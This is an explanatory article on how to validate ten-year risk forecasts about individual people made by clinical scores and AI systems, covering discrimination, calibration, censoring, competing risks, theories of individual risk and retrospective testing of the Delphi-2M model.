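# How to validate ten-year predictions that AI systems make about individual people

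## What a ten-year forecast about one person claims, and how it is scored

A ten-year forecast about a person gives the probability that a particular event will happen to them within the next ten years, such as a 12% chance of a heart attack. For decades, doctors have used short formulas to calculate such probabilities from a few measurements and decide who should take drugs for blood pressure or cholesterol. AI systems now make such forecasts for many more outcomes. Validating them means finding out whether the probabilities can be trusted.

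Suppose a woman receives the 12% forecast in December 2026. If she reaches December 2036 without a heart attack, that gives the forecast little support, since a forecast of 2% would have fitted the result even better. A heart attack wouldn't refute the forecast either, because it gave her a 12% chance of having one. Researchers can instead check a large set of forecasts made in the same way, to see whether about 12% of the people given 12% have a heart attack and whether heart attacks are more common among people given higher risks.

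The event also needs an exact definition. The best-known heart scores all cover ten years but predict different events, so they can give the same person different percentages without any of them being wrong. The European SCORE predicts death from cardiovascular disease. The American Pooled Cohort Equations predict a first heart attack, a stroke or death from coronary disease, and the 1998 Framingham score predicts coronary disease, including angina (Sofogianni, Stalikas and colleagues, 2022, *Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Models and Scores in the Era of Personalized Medicine*).

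### Two kinds of AI system

Some systems learn directly from people's records. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, which was trained on the health histories of about 400,000 British volunteers and gives rates for more than 1,000 diseases. *Bayesian Framework Integrates Health Records and Genetics to Predict Risk* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a newer multi-disease model that adds genetic data. Systems like these output rates or probabilities, which can be scored.

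The other kind is the general assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, which wasn't built for forecasting but which people ask about their future. It can give a scorable answer if asked the right question. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) turned cancer patients' records into short case descriptions and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol predict how long each patient would survive.

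Most users ask less precise questions. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), a columnist gave ChatGPT data on 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements and asked it to grade his heart health. ChatGPT gave him an F, but his doctor disagreed and put his risk of a heart attack very low. When the columnist repeated the question, ChatGPT's grade varied between F and B (OpenAI could not reproduce swings that large), and Claude's varied between C and B-minus. This is one man's experience with products in early testing. But even if the grade had always been F, it would have been useless as a forecast, because it doesn't include an event, date or probability, so nothing that happens to him by 2036 could show that it was wrong.

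Words like "fairly likely" are not much better. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how language models put probabilities and uncertainty into everyday language. The models were generally consistent in their wording, but it matched the underlying numbers poorly. Anyone who wants to check an assistant's forecast later should therefore ask it for a percentage, an event and a date.

### The timing problem

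A forecast made in December 2026 comes due in December 2036, and the system that made it will almost certainly be out of service by then. Anthropic has deprecated most of its models around a year after release, according to its help page *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*. Its *Model deprecations* page shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was retired on 19 February 2026. OpenAI can retire models faster. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, about two weeks later. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that three GPT-5.1 models followed on 11 March, though software developers kept access to them.

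So a ten-year study that starts now with a leading assistant would probably end up evaluating a model that most people stopped using eight or nine years earlier. The study might not even finish if its design requires putting new questions to the same model along the way. Anthropic acknowledges in a newer copy of its retirement list that researchers "lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies". The company has promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and hopes to make old models public again.

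Models trained on records are less exposed to this. Delphi-2M has only 2.2 million parameters, and anyone who keeps the file can run it again in 2036.

Most methods for checking long forecasts about individuals come from medicine, because some of its ten-year forecasts have already run their full term. Framingham forecasts from 1998 could be checked in 2008, and forecasts that doctors made with the Pooled Cohort Equations in 2013 could be checked in 2023. The first forecasts from QRISK3, the English score of 2017, reach the ten-year mark next year. Sofogianni and colleagues conclude that most heart risk scores either had not been tested outside the population they came from, or predicted too much or too little risk when tested elsewhere.

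### Ranking people

Discrimination is how well forecasts rank people who will have the event above those who will not. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the event was given a higher forecast than a randomly chosen person who does not.

Suppose five people receive forecasts of their heart attack risk. Two of them have heart attacks, and their forecasts were 30% and 12%. The other three do not, and theirs were 20%, 8% and 5%. That makes six pairs of one person who had a heart attack and one who did not. The 30% forecast is higher than all three forecasts in the second group, and the 12% forecast is higher than two of them. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For survival data, researchers use a related measure, the C-index, which counts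 how often the person with the higher forecast has the event sooner.

Delphi-2M's average AUC is 0.76, and 0.70 when the forecast is made ten years before the diagnosis. In *Can we really ‘learn the natural history of human disease’?*, a post for the Dutch statistical society VVSOR, the statistician Mark van de Wiel could not tell which of two things the ten-year figure measures for a disease like diabetes. It could measure how well the model predicts who will develop diabetes more than ten years from now, which excludes everyone who develops it sooner, or who will have it at the ten-year mark, which includes the early cases and is much easier to predict. He also objects to scoring the model as if it made yes-or-no predictions, when it predicts the timing of events.

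An AUC also depends on who is in the test. Age alone will rank people aged 30 to 80 quite well. The same model can look poor in a group of very similar people. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 70 guidance papers and found this problem in several of them. Shmatko and colleagues deal with the age problem by computing Delphi-2M's AUC within age groups.

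### Getting the numbers right

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The simplest check is the observed-to-expected ratio. If 1,000 people each receive a forecast of 10%, the expected number of events is 100. If 70 happen, the ratio is 0.7 and the forecasts were too high. Some papers divide expected events by observed events instead, so comparing ratios across papers requires checking which version each one uses.

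The ratio can be 1 even when the forecasts are bad. Suppose 500 people receive a forecast of 5% and another 500 receive 15%, and then 50 people in each group have the event. The forecasts add up to 100 expected events and 100 happened, so the ratio is 1, but every forecast was off by five points. For this reason, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) recommends a calibration plot, which compares predicted with observed risk across the full range. It also describes the calibration slope, which falls below 1 when low forecasts are too low and high forecasts are too high, as they are here.

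The Brier score takes in ranking and calibration at once. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0, and lower is better. A 12% forecast costs (1 − 0.12)² = 0.774 if the heart attack happens and 0.12² = 0.014 if it does not. If everyone in a group receives the same forecast *q* and a share *p* of them has the event, the average comes out at

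*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The second term is zero only when the forecast equals the true frequency. Statisticians call such a score proper, meaning that a forecaster cannot improve it on average by reporting anything other than the right probability.

The formula also shows that a large error in the forecast can barely change the score. With 70 events among 1,000 people, a forecast of 7% for everyone scores 0.0651, and a forecast of 10% for everyone scores 0.0660. The second forecast overstates the risk by more than 40%, but its score is only 0.0009 higher. The first term, which depends only on how common the event is, accounts for nearly all of both scores. That term would be 0.25 for an event that happens to half the group and about 0.01 for an event that happens to one person in a hundred, so Brier scores for different diseases cannot be compared.

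Researchers therefore often convert the score into skill, which measures the model's improvement over a simple reference forecast. Skill equals 1 − (model's Brier score / reference's Brier score). If the reference scores 0.0651 and a model scores 0.0600, the skill is about 8%. Van Calster and colleagues use a reference that assigns everyone the average risk. For ten-year health forecasts, a reference based on age and sex is harder to beat and more informative, because it is already well known that older people have more heart attacks.

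### Good ranking with bad numbers, and the reverse

The AUC depends only on how a model ranks people by risk. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant and has an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its predicted risks by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but every woman would then appear to be at low risk, including those who almost certainly have cancer. Conversely, a model that gives everyone a 10% risk in a population where 10% have the event is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5.

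Published studies show milder versions of this. *Development and External Validation of a Home-based Risk Prediction Model*, a study of when women reach menopause, reports a C-statistic (another name for the AUC) of 0.888 in a new group of women, which is very good. But the predicted ten-year risks were too low, and about 1.2 events occurred for every one expected. In *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (2026), the Pooled Cohort Equations ranked people reasonably well in an American test group, with an AUC of 0.777 averaged over time, but predicted 1.7 times as many events as happened.

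A general assistant can rank patients poorly and give badly calibrated probabilities, yet still predict survival time with a smaller average error than a trained model. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues compared GPT-5.6-Sol with random survival forests, statistical models that they trained separately for each type of cancer. For prostate cancer in one of their two patient groups, the assistant's predicted survival time was wrong by 5.5 years on average, which is still a large error for a patient, and the trained model's by 6.6. But the assistant's C-index was lower, at 0.75 against 0.82, and it ranked patients less well for every cancer in both groups. Its survival curves were often poorly calibrated, as were the trained model's in one of the two groups. The assistant's errors grew with the horizon, mostly in the direction of underestimating survival.

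Published tests often leave out calibration. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, a review of scores that predict which patients are about to get worse, found that 82% of the articles testing a score on new patients reported discrimination and only 18% reported calibration. Those scores are short-term, but leaving out calibration matters more for a ten-year forecast that someone reads about themselves, because a 12% risk is a statement about frequency, which a high AUC does not support.

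### People who leave and people who die

Calculating any of these measures requires knowing what happened to each person, and over ten years some of that information goes missing. Censoring means losing track of a person before the ten years are up, for example because they move abroad. A competing risk is an event, usually death from another cause, that makes the predicted event impossible. For example, a person who dies of cancer can no longer have a heart attack. Analysts should not treat both as missing data, because a censored person may still have the predicted event.

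In an invented group of 1,000 people in their early eighties, each person has a forecast of a 12% chance of a heart attack within ten years.

- In the first five years 60 have a heart attack and 340 die of something else. That leaves 600.
- At the five-year mark 200 of the 600 move away and drop out of the records.
- Among the 400 who stay, 40 have a heart attack in the next five years, 120 die of something else, and 240 reach the end without either.

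If the 200 who left fared like the 400 who stayed, another 20 of them had heart attacks that nobody recorded. The true total would then be 120 out of 1,000, exactly as forecast. Whether the evaluation shows this depends on how it counts the people who left.

| Way of counting | Calculation | Observed risk | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the leavers had no heart attacks | 100 / 1,000 | 10.0% | 0.83 |
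| Drop the leavers | 100 / 800 | 12.5% | 1.04 |
| Drop the leavers and those who died of something else | 100 / 340 | 29.4% | 2.45 |
| Kaplan–Meier, with other deaths counted as leaving | 1 − 0.94 × 0.90 | 15.4% | 1.28 |
| Cumulative incidence | 0.06 + 0.60 × 0.10 | 12.0% | 1.00 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | (60 + 40 × 1.5) / 1,000 | 12.0% | 1.00 |

Dropping everyone with an incomplete record causes the largest error. It keeps every recorded heart attack but removes 660 people who had none while they were being followed, so a correct forecast looks less than half as high as it should be.

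The Kaplan–Meier estimate, the standard tool for censored data, divides the ten years into steps, finds the share of people still under observation who get through each step without the event, and multiplies those shares. (The example needs only two steps because it assumes that the heart attacks in each half come before the other deaths.) In the first half 94% get through, and in the second 90% of the remaining 400 do, so 84.6% get through both and the risk is 15.4%. This method treats people who moved away as if they would have gone on like those who stayed, which is sensible. But if the analyst enters deaths from other causes as censoring, it treats the dead the same way, and the 15.4% is then the risk in an imaginary world where nobody dies of anything else first.

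Cumulative incidence corrects this. It multiplies the second-half risk by the 60% chance of reaching that point alive and without a heart attack, and so adds 6% and 6% to get 12%. Inverse-probability weighting gives the same figure. Of the 600 people who were still eligible at five years, two-thirds were still being followed, so each of them counts as one and a half people to represent similar people who left. Both corrections assume that the people who left resemble those who stayed, at least after the analyst matches them on what the records contain. If the sickest people left to live with relatives, and the records do not show who was sick, neither method can account for the heart attacks they had after leaving.

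The difference also matters in real data. *Lessons learnt when accounting for competing events in the external validation* (Ramspek, Teece and colleagues, 2021) tested a widely recommended formula for the risk of kidney failure on 13,489 Swedish patients with advanced kidney disease. Within five years, 20% of them had kidney failure and 25% had died without it. With Kaplan–Meier, the five-year calibration looked excellent. With cumulative incidence, the observed-to-expected ratio was 0.76, and in the tenth of patients with the highest forecasts, which averaged 81%, only 58% had kidney failure. By five years, each patient has either had kidney failure, died without it, or survived without it. The Kaplan–Meier probabilities of these three outcomes added up to 120%, instead of the 100% that cumulative incidence gives.

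The formula had passed earlier tests because its developers had also treated deaths as censoring, so the forecasts and the outcomes used to check them contained the same error and agreed. The error grows with a longer horizon because more people die of other causes. The ratio was still 0.94 at two years, but the gap could be large in a ten-year forecast for an eighty-year-old.

Ranking measures have the same problem. The ordinary C-index treats a patient who died without having the event as someone who might still have it later. Ramspek and colleagues describe a simple fix for studies that lose few people to follow-up, in which the comparison keeps the patients who died and sets their time to the event to infinity. No such fix exists for events that haven't happened yet. In one of the groups that Zambrano Chaves and colleagues used, more than half the breast cancer patients were still alive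 at 20 years, so the reported error there is closer to a lower bound than to the true error.

*Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction*, the heart-risk study that tested the Pooled Cohort Equations, is an example of a usable report. It gives both a C-index of 0.731 and a ten-year expected-to-observed ratio of 1.02 for its own model, with deaths from other causes taken into account. These results come from 15,931 people in a lung screening trial who were not in the model's training data.

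### Testing a model on new people

These measures are informative only when they are computed on people whose data were not used to build the model. Temporal validation tests a fixed model on people from a later period, and external validation tests it on people from another place, health system or study. Many methodologists count temporal validation as a weak form of external validation, since only the time period has changed. Recalibration adjusts a model's predicted risks to match the frequencies observed in a new population, without rebuilding the model.

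In the menopause study, for instance, the researchers lowered the model's baseline chance of going ten years without menopause from 47% to 32%, which brought the predictions close to what had happened. This kind of adjustment doesn't change the order of the forecasts, so it can't help a model that ranks people badly. Some of the guidance that Binuya and colleagues reviewed therefore treats poor discrimination as the worse fault. That is reasonable for a hospital that can recalibrate the model with local outcomes. Someone who asks an assistant about their own heart has no such data, so they can't correct a badly calibrated risk of 12%.

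## Theory: whether a single person's probability can be tested at all

Even if 12% of the people who receive a 12% forecast have a heart attack within ten years, that doesn't show that 12% was the right number for any one of them. Everyone in a population might have a 12% risk, or 12% of people might be certain to have a heart attack and the rest certain not to. A random sample would look the same in either case, because each person goes through the ten years only once. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) makes the same point about scores that predict whether offenders will be violent again. A group's risk is the average of its members' risks, and nobody can work out the individual risks from the members' outcomes.

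### Two calibrated models that disagree

Suppose that smoking and high blood pressure divide 1,000 people into four groups of 250. The table gives the (invented) share of each group that has a heart attack within ten years, and the forecasts of two models, one using only smoking and the other only blood pressure.

| | Normal blood pressure | High blood pressure | Smoking model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
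| Non-smokers | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Smokers | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Blood-pressure model's forecast | 5% | 15% | |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. Of the 500 non-smokers, 25 (5%) have a heart attack, as do 25 of the 500 people with normal blood pressure. The models also have the same AUC (0.64) and the same Brier score (0.0875), so none of these measures can be used to choose between them. But a non-smoker with high blood pressure gets 5% from the smoking model and 15% from the blood-pressure model. For half of the 1,000 people, the two forecasts differ by a factor of three. If doctors prescribe statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) to everyone above 10%, the choice of model determines which of those 500 people get them.

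A model that uses both traits gives this person a 10% risk and has a higher AUC, 0.71. But 10% may not be this person's true risk, because the 250 people in that group may differ in other ways. If half of them have a family history of heart disease, the risk could be 20% for that half and 0% for the rest. The reference class problem is that everyone belongs to many groups with different event rates, and those rates don't determine which group is the right one to use.

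### What an individual risk could be

In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) reviews the main interpretations of probability and asks what one person's risk could mean under each.

- Classical probability counts equally likely outcomes, as with cards or dice. It applies to a single deal, but nobody can list the equally likely futures of a heart.
- Enumerative probability is the share of a finite group that has some attribute. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid thinks the number came from a testing company's website, which gave "up to 87%" for carriers of certain faulty genes, so it described a group.
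- Frequency probability is the rate that an endless series of trials under identical conditions would approach.
- Formal probability is whatever number appears in a statistical model. Dawid finds it remarkable how little statisticians discuss what it means. The rates that Delphi-2M produces are of this kind.
- Metaphysical probability is an average over imagined reruns of history, which Dawid considers closer to science fiction than to science.
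- Personal probability gives the odds at which a particular person would bet, given what they know. Two people with different information can hold different probabilities without either being wrong.
- Propensity, or objective chance, belongs to the situation itself, just as a lump of arsenic has a propensity to kill whoever eats it. There is little guidance on how to measure it.
- Logical probability is also objective, but it depends on the evidence. It has no routine method of calculation either.

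Enumerative and frequency probabilities describe groups, so applying them to one person requires a further argument. A frequentist has to assume that the person is identical to the rest of the group in every relevant respect. Someone who uses personal probability only has to assume that they know nothing that would distinguish one member from another. Statisticians call this exchangeability. If it holds and the group's long-run rate is known, that rate is the right probability for each member. The assumption fails once the forecaster knows something relevant about the person, as they usually do with a real patient.

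Exchangeability doesn't always lead to a single answer. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. A forecaster who knows nothing that distinguishes the students or the exams could use either Karl's failure rate in his other exams or the other students' failure rate in statistics. Both are legitimate, and they will usually differ, like the 5% and 15% above. Adding more detail may not help, because nobody has shown that the rates converge as the groups get narrower, and with enough detail no one else matches the patient.

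Dawid then works in the opposite direction, taking a forecaster's probabilities for individual cases as given and asking which outcomes would discredit them. Suppose it rains every second day and a weather forecaster always announces 50%. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated over all days but not over the odd-numbered days, when it either always rains or never does. Dawid's strictest requirement is calibration on every subset of days that anyone could select using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. If two forecasters use the same information and both meet this requirement, their probabilities must become almost identical in the long run.

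This is the closest the theory comes to deriving individual risks from outcomes, but it doesn't determine any single patient's risk. The result holds only in the limit of infinitely many forecasts, so changing the forecasts for a finite number of people would not affect it. No method can guarantee this kind of calibration whatever the outcomes, and forecasters with more information will arrive at different probabilities. Dawid concludes that objective individual risks don't exist. He would still state a probability for a particular person, as a bet based on everything he knows about them. Other people could have limited confidence in that probability if his forecasts for many other cases had passed such tests.

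### How much models disagree in practice

Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, measured how much a person's estimated heart risk changes when researchers make different reasonable choices. They used the records of about 3.9 million English patients and set 200,000 aside for comparing the models. Their starting model had the same predictors as QRISK2, the score English doctors were using at the time. They then added information step by step. The table shows, for women whose ten-year risk was 9–10% in the starting model, the range containing the middle 95% of their new risks.

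| Added at this step | Range of new risks |
|---|---|
| The extra predictors in QRISK3 | 8.0–13.5% |
| Alcohol abuse, anxiety, thickened heart muscle, frequent use of health care | 7.7–16.1% |
| Calendar year | 4.9–15.0% |
| Region | 4.6–15.5% |
| Better estimates of missing measurements | 4.4–16.3% |

The C-index for women rose only from 0.86 to 0.87, so the usual test of ranking would hardly have distinguished these models.

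Calendar year made the largest difference. Cardiovascular disease became about 4% less common each year, and a model that ignores this applies the higher rates of earlier years to today's patients. Among English patients in 2016, the final model moved about 3.8 million people, 57% of those above the 10% threshold for statins, to below it. If the trend is real and not a result of changes in record-keeping, ignoring it is an error that can be found by comparing predictions with outcomes. The rest of the disagreement is harder to resolve because it comes from using different information about the same person.

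*Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) compared 19 techniques on 3.66 million English patients. Nearly all the models used the same predictors, and all had a C-index of about 0.87. For patients with a QRISK3 risk of about 10%, a random forest gave risks between 2.9% and 9.2%, and a neural network between 2.4% and 7.2%. Of the 223,815 patients whom QRISK3 put above a 7.5% threshold, 57.8% would fall below it with another model.

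Good models disagree less than these numbers imply. The neural network's risks were almost always lower than QRISK3's, with 95% of the differences between 23.2 points lower and 0.1 points higher. Two models calibrated on the same people can't differ so consistently in one direction, because both average forecasts must equal the event rate. Many of the machine-learning models had treated patients who dropped out of the records as if they had stayed free of heart disease, so their forecasts were too low. The Brier scores were about 0.03 for all the models, so they didn't show this problem. But the low forecasts don't explain all of the disagreement. When Li and colleagues removed the patients with incomplete records, the risks changed in size but varied as much as before.

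Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that more data would not solve the problem either. They studied the diagnosis of ovarian tumours, where the outcome is available immediately. They trained models using 594 combinations of 33 modelling choices, 6 ways of handling the data and 3 hospitals. They trained each combination on 100 random samples and applied all 59,400 resulting models to the same 100 patients. They then repeated this with larger, artificial samples generated from real patients' data.

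With a single recipe, increasing the training sample from 400 to 10,000 patients reduced the average spread of a patient's estimates from 22 percentage points to 4. Across all the recipes, the spread fell only from 46 points to 39. The average AUC was 0.92 or 0.93 throughout. Some of the models were much worse than average, and a few would have been harmful as guides to treatment, so the spread among good models must be smaller than 39 points. But every recipe used the same six predictors. Disagreement between models that use different traits, as in the smoking example, would add to this spread.

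A smaller study suggests that checking calibration removes the most extreme disagreements. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) applied five modelling techniques to data from 6,087 patients who might have a blood clot in the leg. One patient's probability was 36% in a logistic regression, 37% in a neural network and 3% in a random forest, but the random forest was clearly miscalibrated. The three models with the highest AUC (0.84) gave more similar probabilities. Even so, their probabilities for another patient were 2.8%, 1.1% and 1.2%, which fall on both sides of the 2% threshold for treating a clot as possible.

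### Calibration in many groups at once

Among people with high blood pressure, the smoking model gives non-smokers a 5% risk of a heart attack, but 10% of them have one. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) turns this kind of check into a requirement called multicalibration, which means that forecasts must be calibrated, within a chosen tolerance, inside every group on a list. The groups can overlap, and the list can be very long. For example, it could include every group defined by a combination of four traits.

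In the smoking example, both simple models fail with a list of just four groups: smokers, non-smokers, people with high blood pressure and people with normal blood pressure. The only forecasts that pass exactly are 0%, 10%, 10% and 20%.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give a method for producing such forecasts. It starts from any model and looks for a group in which people with the same forecast have too many or too few events for that forecast. It then shifts those people's forecasts and repeats until no such group is left. They prove that the process ends and that it barely reduces overall accuracy.

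The method needs people whose outcomes are known, which for a ten-year forecast means ten years of follow-up. The proven upper limit on how many people it needs grows in proportion to

log(number of groups) / (tolerance^5.5 × smallest group's share of the population^1.5)

Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles this limit. But halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45, and halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by almost 3.

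A list of all possible groups would include groups of one person, and the forecasts would then have to be perfect. After the ten years, one can also always find some group that had more heart attacks than forecast, perhaps by bad luck. The guarantee therefore covers only fairly large groups that can be identified from the data beforehand. For the woman with a 12% forecast, it means that 12% is about right on average for the people with that forecast in each listed group she belongs to, as long as there are enough of them. This is a much stronger guarantee than ordinary calibration, but it doesn't cover traits that nobody recorded, and it can't correct biased records. If doctors systematically missed heart attacks in one group, multicalibrated forecasts would reproduce the error.

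### Forecasts that no permitted test can reject

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, begin with the tests instead of the groups. They imagine a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with an outcome in each. The outcomes are either what really happened or the results of random draws from the program's forecasts, so that a patient with a 12% risk of death "dies" in 12% of draws. If the board can't tell real outcomes from simulated ones, the forecasts are outcome indistinguishable. Formally, every test *A* in a permitted set has to satisfy

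|Pr[*A*(person, real outcome) = 1] − Pr[*A*(person, simulated outcome) = 1]| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest difference allowed.

The strength of the guarantee depends on what the board may look at. If it sees only files and outcomes, passing means having the right average forecast in each of many groups. If it also sees the forecasts, passing is essentially the same as multicalibration and requires a similar amount of data. Two stricter versions let the board ask the program for a forecast on any patient, or read the program's code. Forecasts that pass these versions exist, but producing them can take far more computation.

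Dwork and colleagues argue that auditors should at least be able to query a risk program, not just receive its past forecasts, because queries allow much stronger tests. This requirement is a problem for ten-year forecasts from commercial assistants. If the model is no longer available in 2036, an auditor will have only the stored forecasts.

For the smoking model, one such test outputs 1 for a non-smoker with high blood pressure who has a heart attack, and 0 for everyone else. The chance of a 1 is 0.025 (25 in 1,000) with real outcomes and 0.0125 with outcomes simulated from the model. The test therefore rejects the model if ε is 0.01, but not if ε is 0.02. In a population of 1,000, changing a single person's forecast from 12% to 90% moves the result of any test based only on files and outcomes by less than 0.001, so the guarantee barely constrains any one person's forecast.

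Forecasts can also pass every permitted test and still be far from the true probabilities. Dwork and colleagues describe a population in which half the people are certain to have the event and half are certain not to, but no feasible computation can tell the two groups apart. A forecast of 50% for everyone would pass, and would be the best anyone could make, although it is wrong for each person.

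### What an interval around a risk means

Some risk calculators add an interval to the forecast. CRASH, a calculator for patients with brain injuries, gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval of 47.7% to 69.3%. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains that such intervals show only how much the forecast might have differed if the developers had built the model in the same way from another sample of the same size. They are easily mistaken for a range that contains the patient's true risk.

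One way to calculate the interval is bootstrapping. The developers draw a new sample from their own data, with some patients appearing more than once and others not at all. They rebuild the model on that sample, apply it to the same person, and repeat the process perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Riley and colleagues did this for models of death within 30 days of a heart attack. With 40,830 patients in the training data, the forecasts were fairly stable. With only 500 patients, one patient's forecast was 24% and the interval ran from about 8% to 58%. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, point out that this instability leads to miscalibration in new patients, so it can eventually show up in outcomes.

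An interval can also come from a test on new patients, and then it describes everyone with the same forecast. Riley and colleagues use a breast cancer example in which the forecast was an 80% risk of recurrence within five years. The test data suggested that between 78 and 100 of every 100 patients with that forecast would have a recurrence in that time.

Good models can disagree about a person's risk even when one model's interval is narrow. For the women with a 9–10% heart risk in Pate and colleagues' starting model, the average 95% interval was 9.1–9.9%, but the later models gave them risks from 4.4% to 16.3%. The interval depends on the assumption that the predictors, the technique and the population are all correct. Asking an AI assistant the same question many times measures even less, because it shows only how consistent the answers are, and an assistant that answers 12% every time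 may still be badly calibrated.

An interval can't describe the outcome itself either. Dawid criticises an argument about a card game in which the player has a 75% chance of winning each deal. The argument's proponents calculated a 95% interval of 12–99% for a single deal. But the player either wins or loses, and the 75% already expresses the uncertainty about which will happen.

Riley and colleagues want developers to calculate intervals routinely, though they don't think doctors should always show them to patients. Members of the patient groups they consulted generally wanted to see the uncertainty in their own forecasts. Opponents reply that a probability is hard enough to understand without an interval around it, and that the interval may make patients anxious. How much the width of an interval matters depends on the decision. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample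 size* uses the 10% threshold for statins as an example. An interval of 30–95% is very wide, but the advice would be the same throughout because all of it is above the threshold. An interval of 5–30% is narrower but includes the threshold, so it doesn't settle whether the person should take the drug.

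## Tests on archived records whose outcomes are already known

Researchers can test a new system's ten-year predictions without waiting until 2036. They can give it a person's records as they stood in January 2016, have it predict the next ten years, and compare its predictions with what happened by January 2026.

To test a model on archived records, researchers pick a forecast date and find everyone in the archive who was alive, under observation and free of the disease the model predicts at that time. They remove everything that entered the records later, run the finished model on the rest and store its forecasts. Then they follow each person through the later records and calculate the AUC, the calibration and the other measures. This is difficult because the archive already contains the ten years being predicted, and information from those years can affect which people the researchers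 include, the data the model receives about them, and what it learned in training.

### Holding out people and holding out years

Researchers can keep part of the archive out of the model's training by holding out people, such as a random fifth of everyone in the archive, or years, such as everything after 2015. Only holding out years imitates real forecasting.

Suppose that 10% of the people in an archive had a heart attack between 1996 and 2005, but treatment then improved and only 7% of similar people had one between 2006 and 2015. A model trained on the records up to 2005 would forecast an average risk of 10% for the second decade, and its observed-to-expected ratio would be 0.7. If researchers instead train the model on 80% of the people in the second decade and test it on the other 20%, it learns the 7% rate and gets a perfect ratio of 1. But nobody could have made that forecast in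 2005, because it relies on outcomes recorded after that year.

A new treatment affects ranking less than calibration. If it cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion, the order of the forecasts doesn't change. So when a study has tested only on held-out people, its AUC is a better guide to real forecasting than its calibration.

Reserving later years for testing requires a long archive. A model that predicts ten years ahead directly has to learn from people whose ten-year outcomes were already known on the forecast date. For forecasts dated January 2016, it would learn from records up to January 2006 and outcomes up to January 2016, and would be scored on outcomes from then until January 2026. A model that learns short-term rates and chains them together doesn't need ten-year outcomes in its training data. Delphi-2M, the British model for more than 1,000 diseases, works this way.

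### How Delphi-2M produces a forecast

Delphi-2M processes a medical history much as a chatbot processes a sentence. It is a modified version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Each history lists the first occurrences of 1,256 diagnoses, and death, with the person's age in days at each event. It also includes the person's sex and rough levels of body mass, smoking and drinking. GPT-2 uses only the order of words, but the time between medical events matters too, so Shmatko and colleagues replaced word position with age. They also made the model predict when the next event will happen, in addition to what it will be.

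For each possible event *j*, the model outputs a rate λ*ⱼ*. The chance that *j* is the next event is its share of all the rates:

λ*ⱼ* / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ*ₙ*)

The average wait until the next event of any kind is 1 divided by the sum of the rates. If the rates are per year, the chance of *j* within one year is 1 − e^(−λ*ⱼ*).

A man might have a yearly rate of 0.01 for a heart attack and 0.49 for all other events together. His next event would then come in two years on average, with a 2% chance of being a heart attack, and his chance of a heart attack within a year would be about 1%. That is at the high end for a man in his early sixties: according to Vicky Hatch, in an article about the model, the risk for British men aged 60 to 65 ranged from 4 in 10,000 per year to about 1 in 100, depending on their earlier diagnoses and habits.

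Those rates would give ten-year risks of 0.4% and 9.5% if they stayed the same for ten years and nobody died of anything else. But heart attacks become more common with age, and every new diagnosis changes the rates, so the model has to simulate the person's future. It draws the next event and its date at random according to the rates, adds the event to the history, recalculates the rates, and repeats until ten years have passed. If 120 of 1,000 simulated futures include a heart attack, the person's predicted risk is 12%.

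Healthy people can go decades without a diagnosis, and during that time the model would have nothing to update its rates on. Shmatko and colleagues therefore added artificial "no event" entries, or padding events, throughout the histories, one every five years on average. These entries became the subject of a dispute.

### What the Delphi-2M tests covered

Shmatko and colleagues trained the model on data up to the end of June 2020 from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, which recruited about half a million volunteers between 2006 and 2010. They tested it mainly on another 100,639 participants, a random 20% of the total. In this group, the average AUC was 0.76, and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. They also used this group to choose the model's settings, which may have made the scores slightly too high.

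Two more tests used a fixed forecast date. In the British test, the researchers took the 471,057 people still alive on 1 July 2020, skipped a year, and scored the diagnoses made between 1 July 2021 and 1 July 2022. Most of these people had also been in the training data, but their later diagnoses had not. In the Danish test, they applied the unchanged model to 1.93 million people aged 50 to 80, with a forecast date of 1 January 2016, and scored outcomes from 2017. The Danish records go back to 1978, but this test also covered only one year of outcomes.

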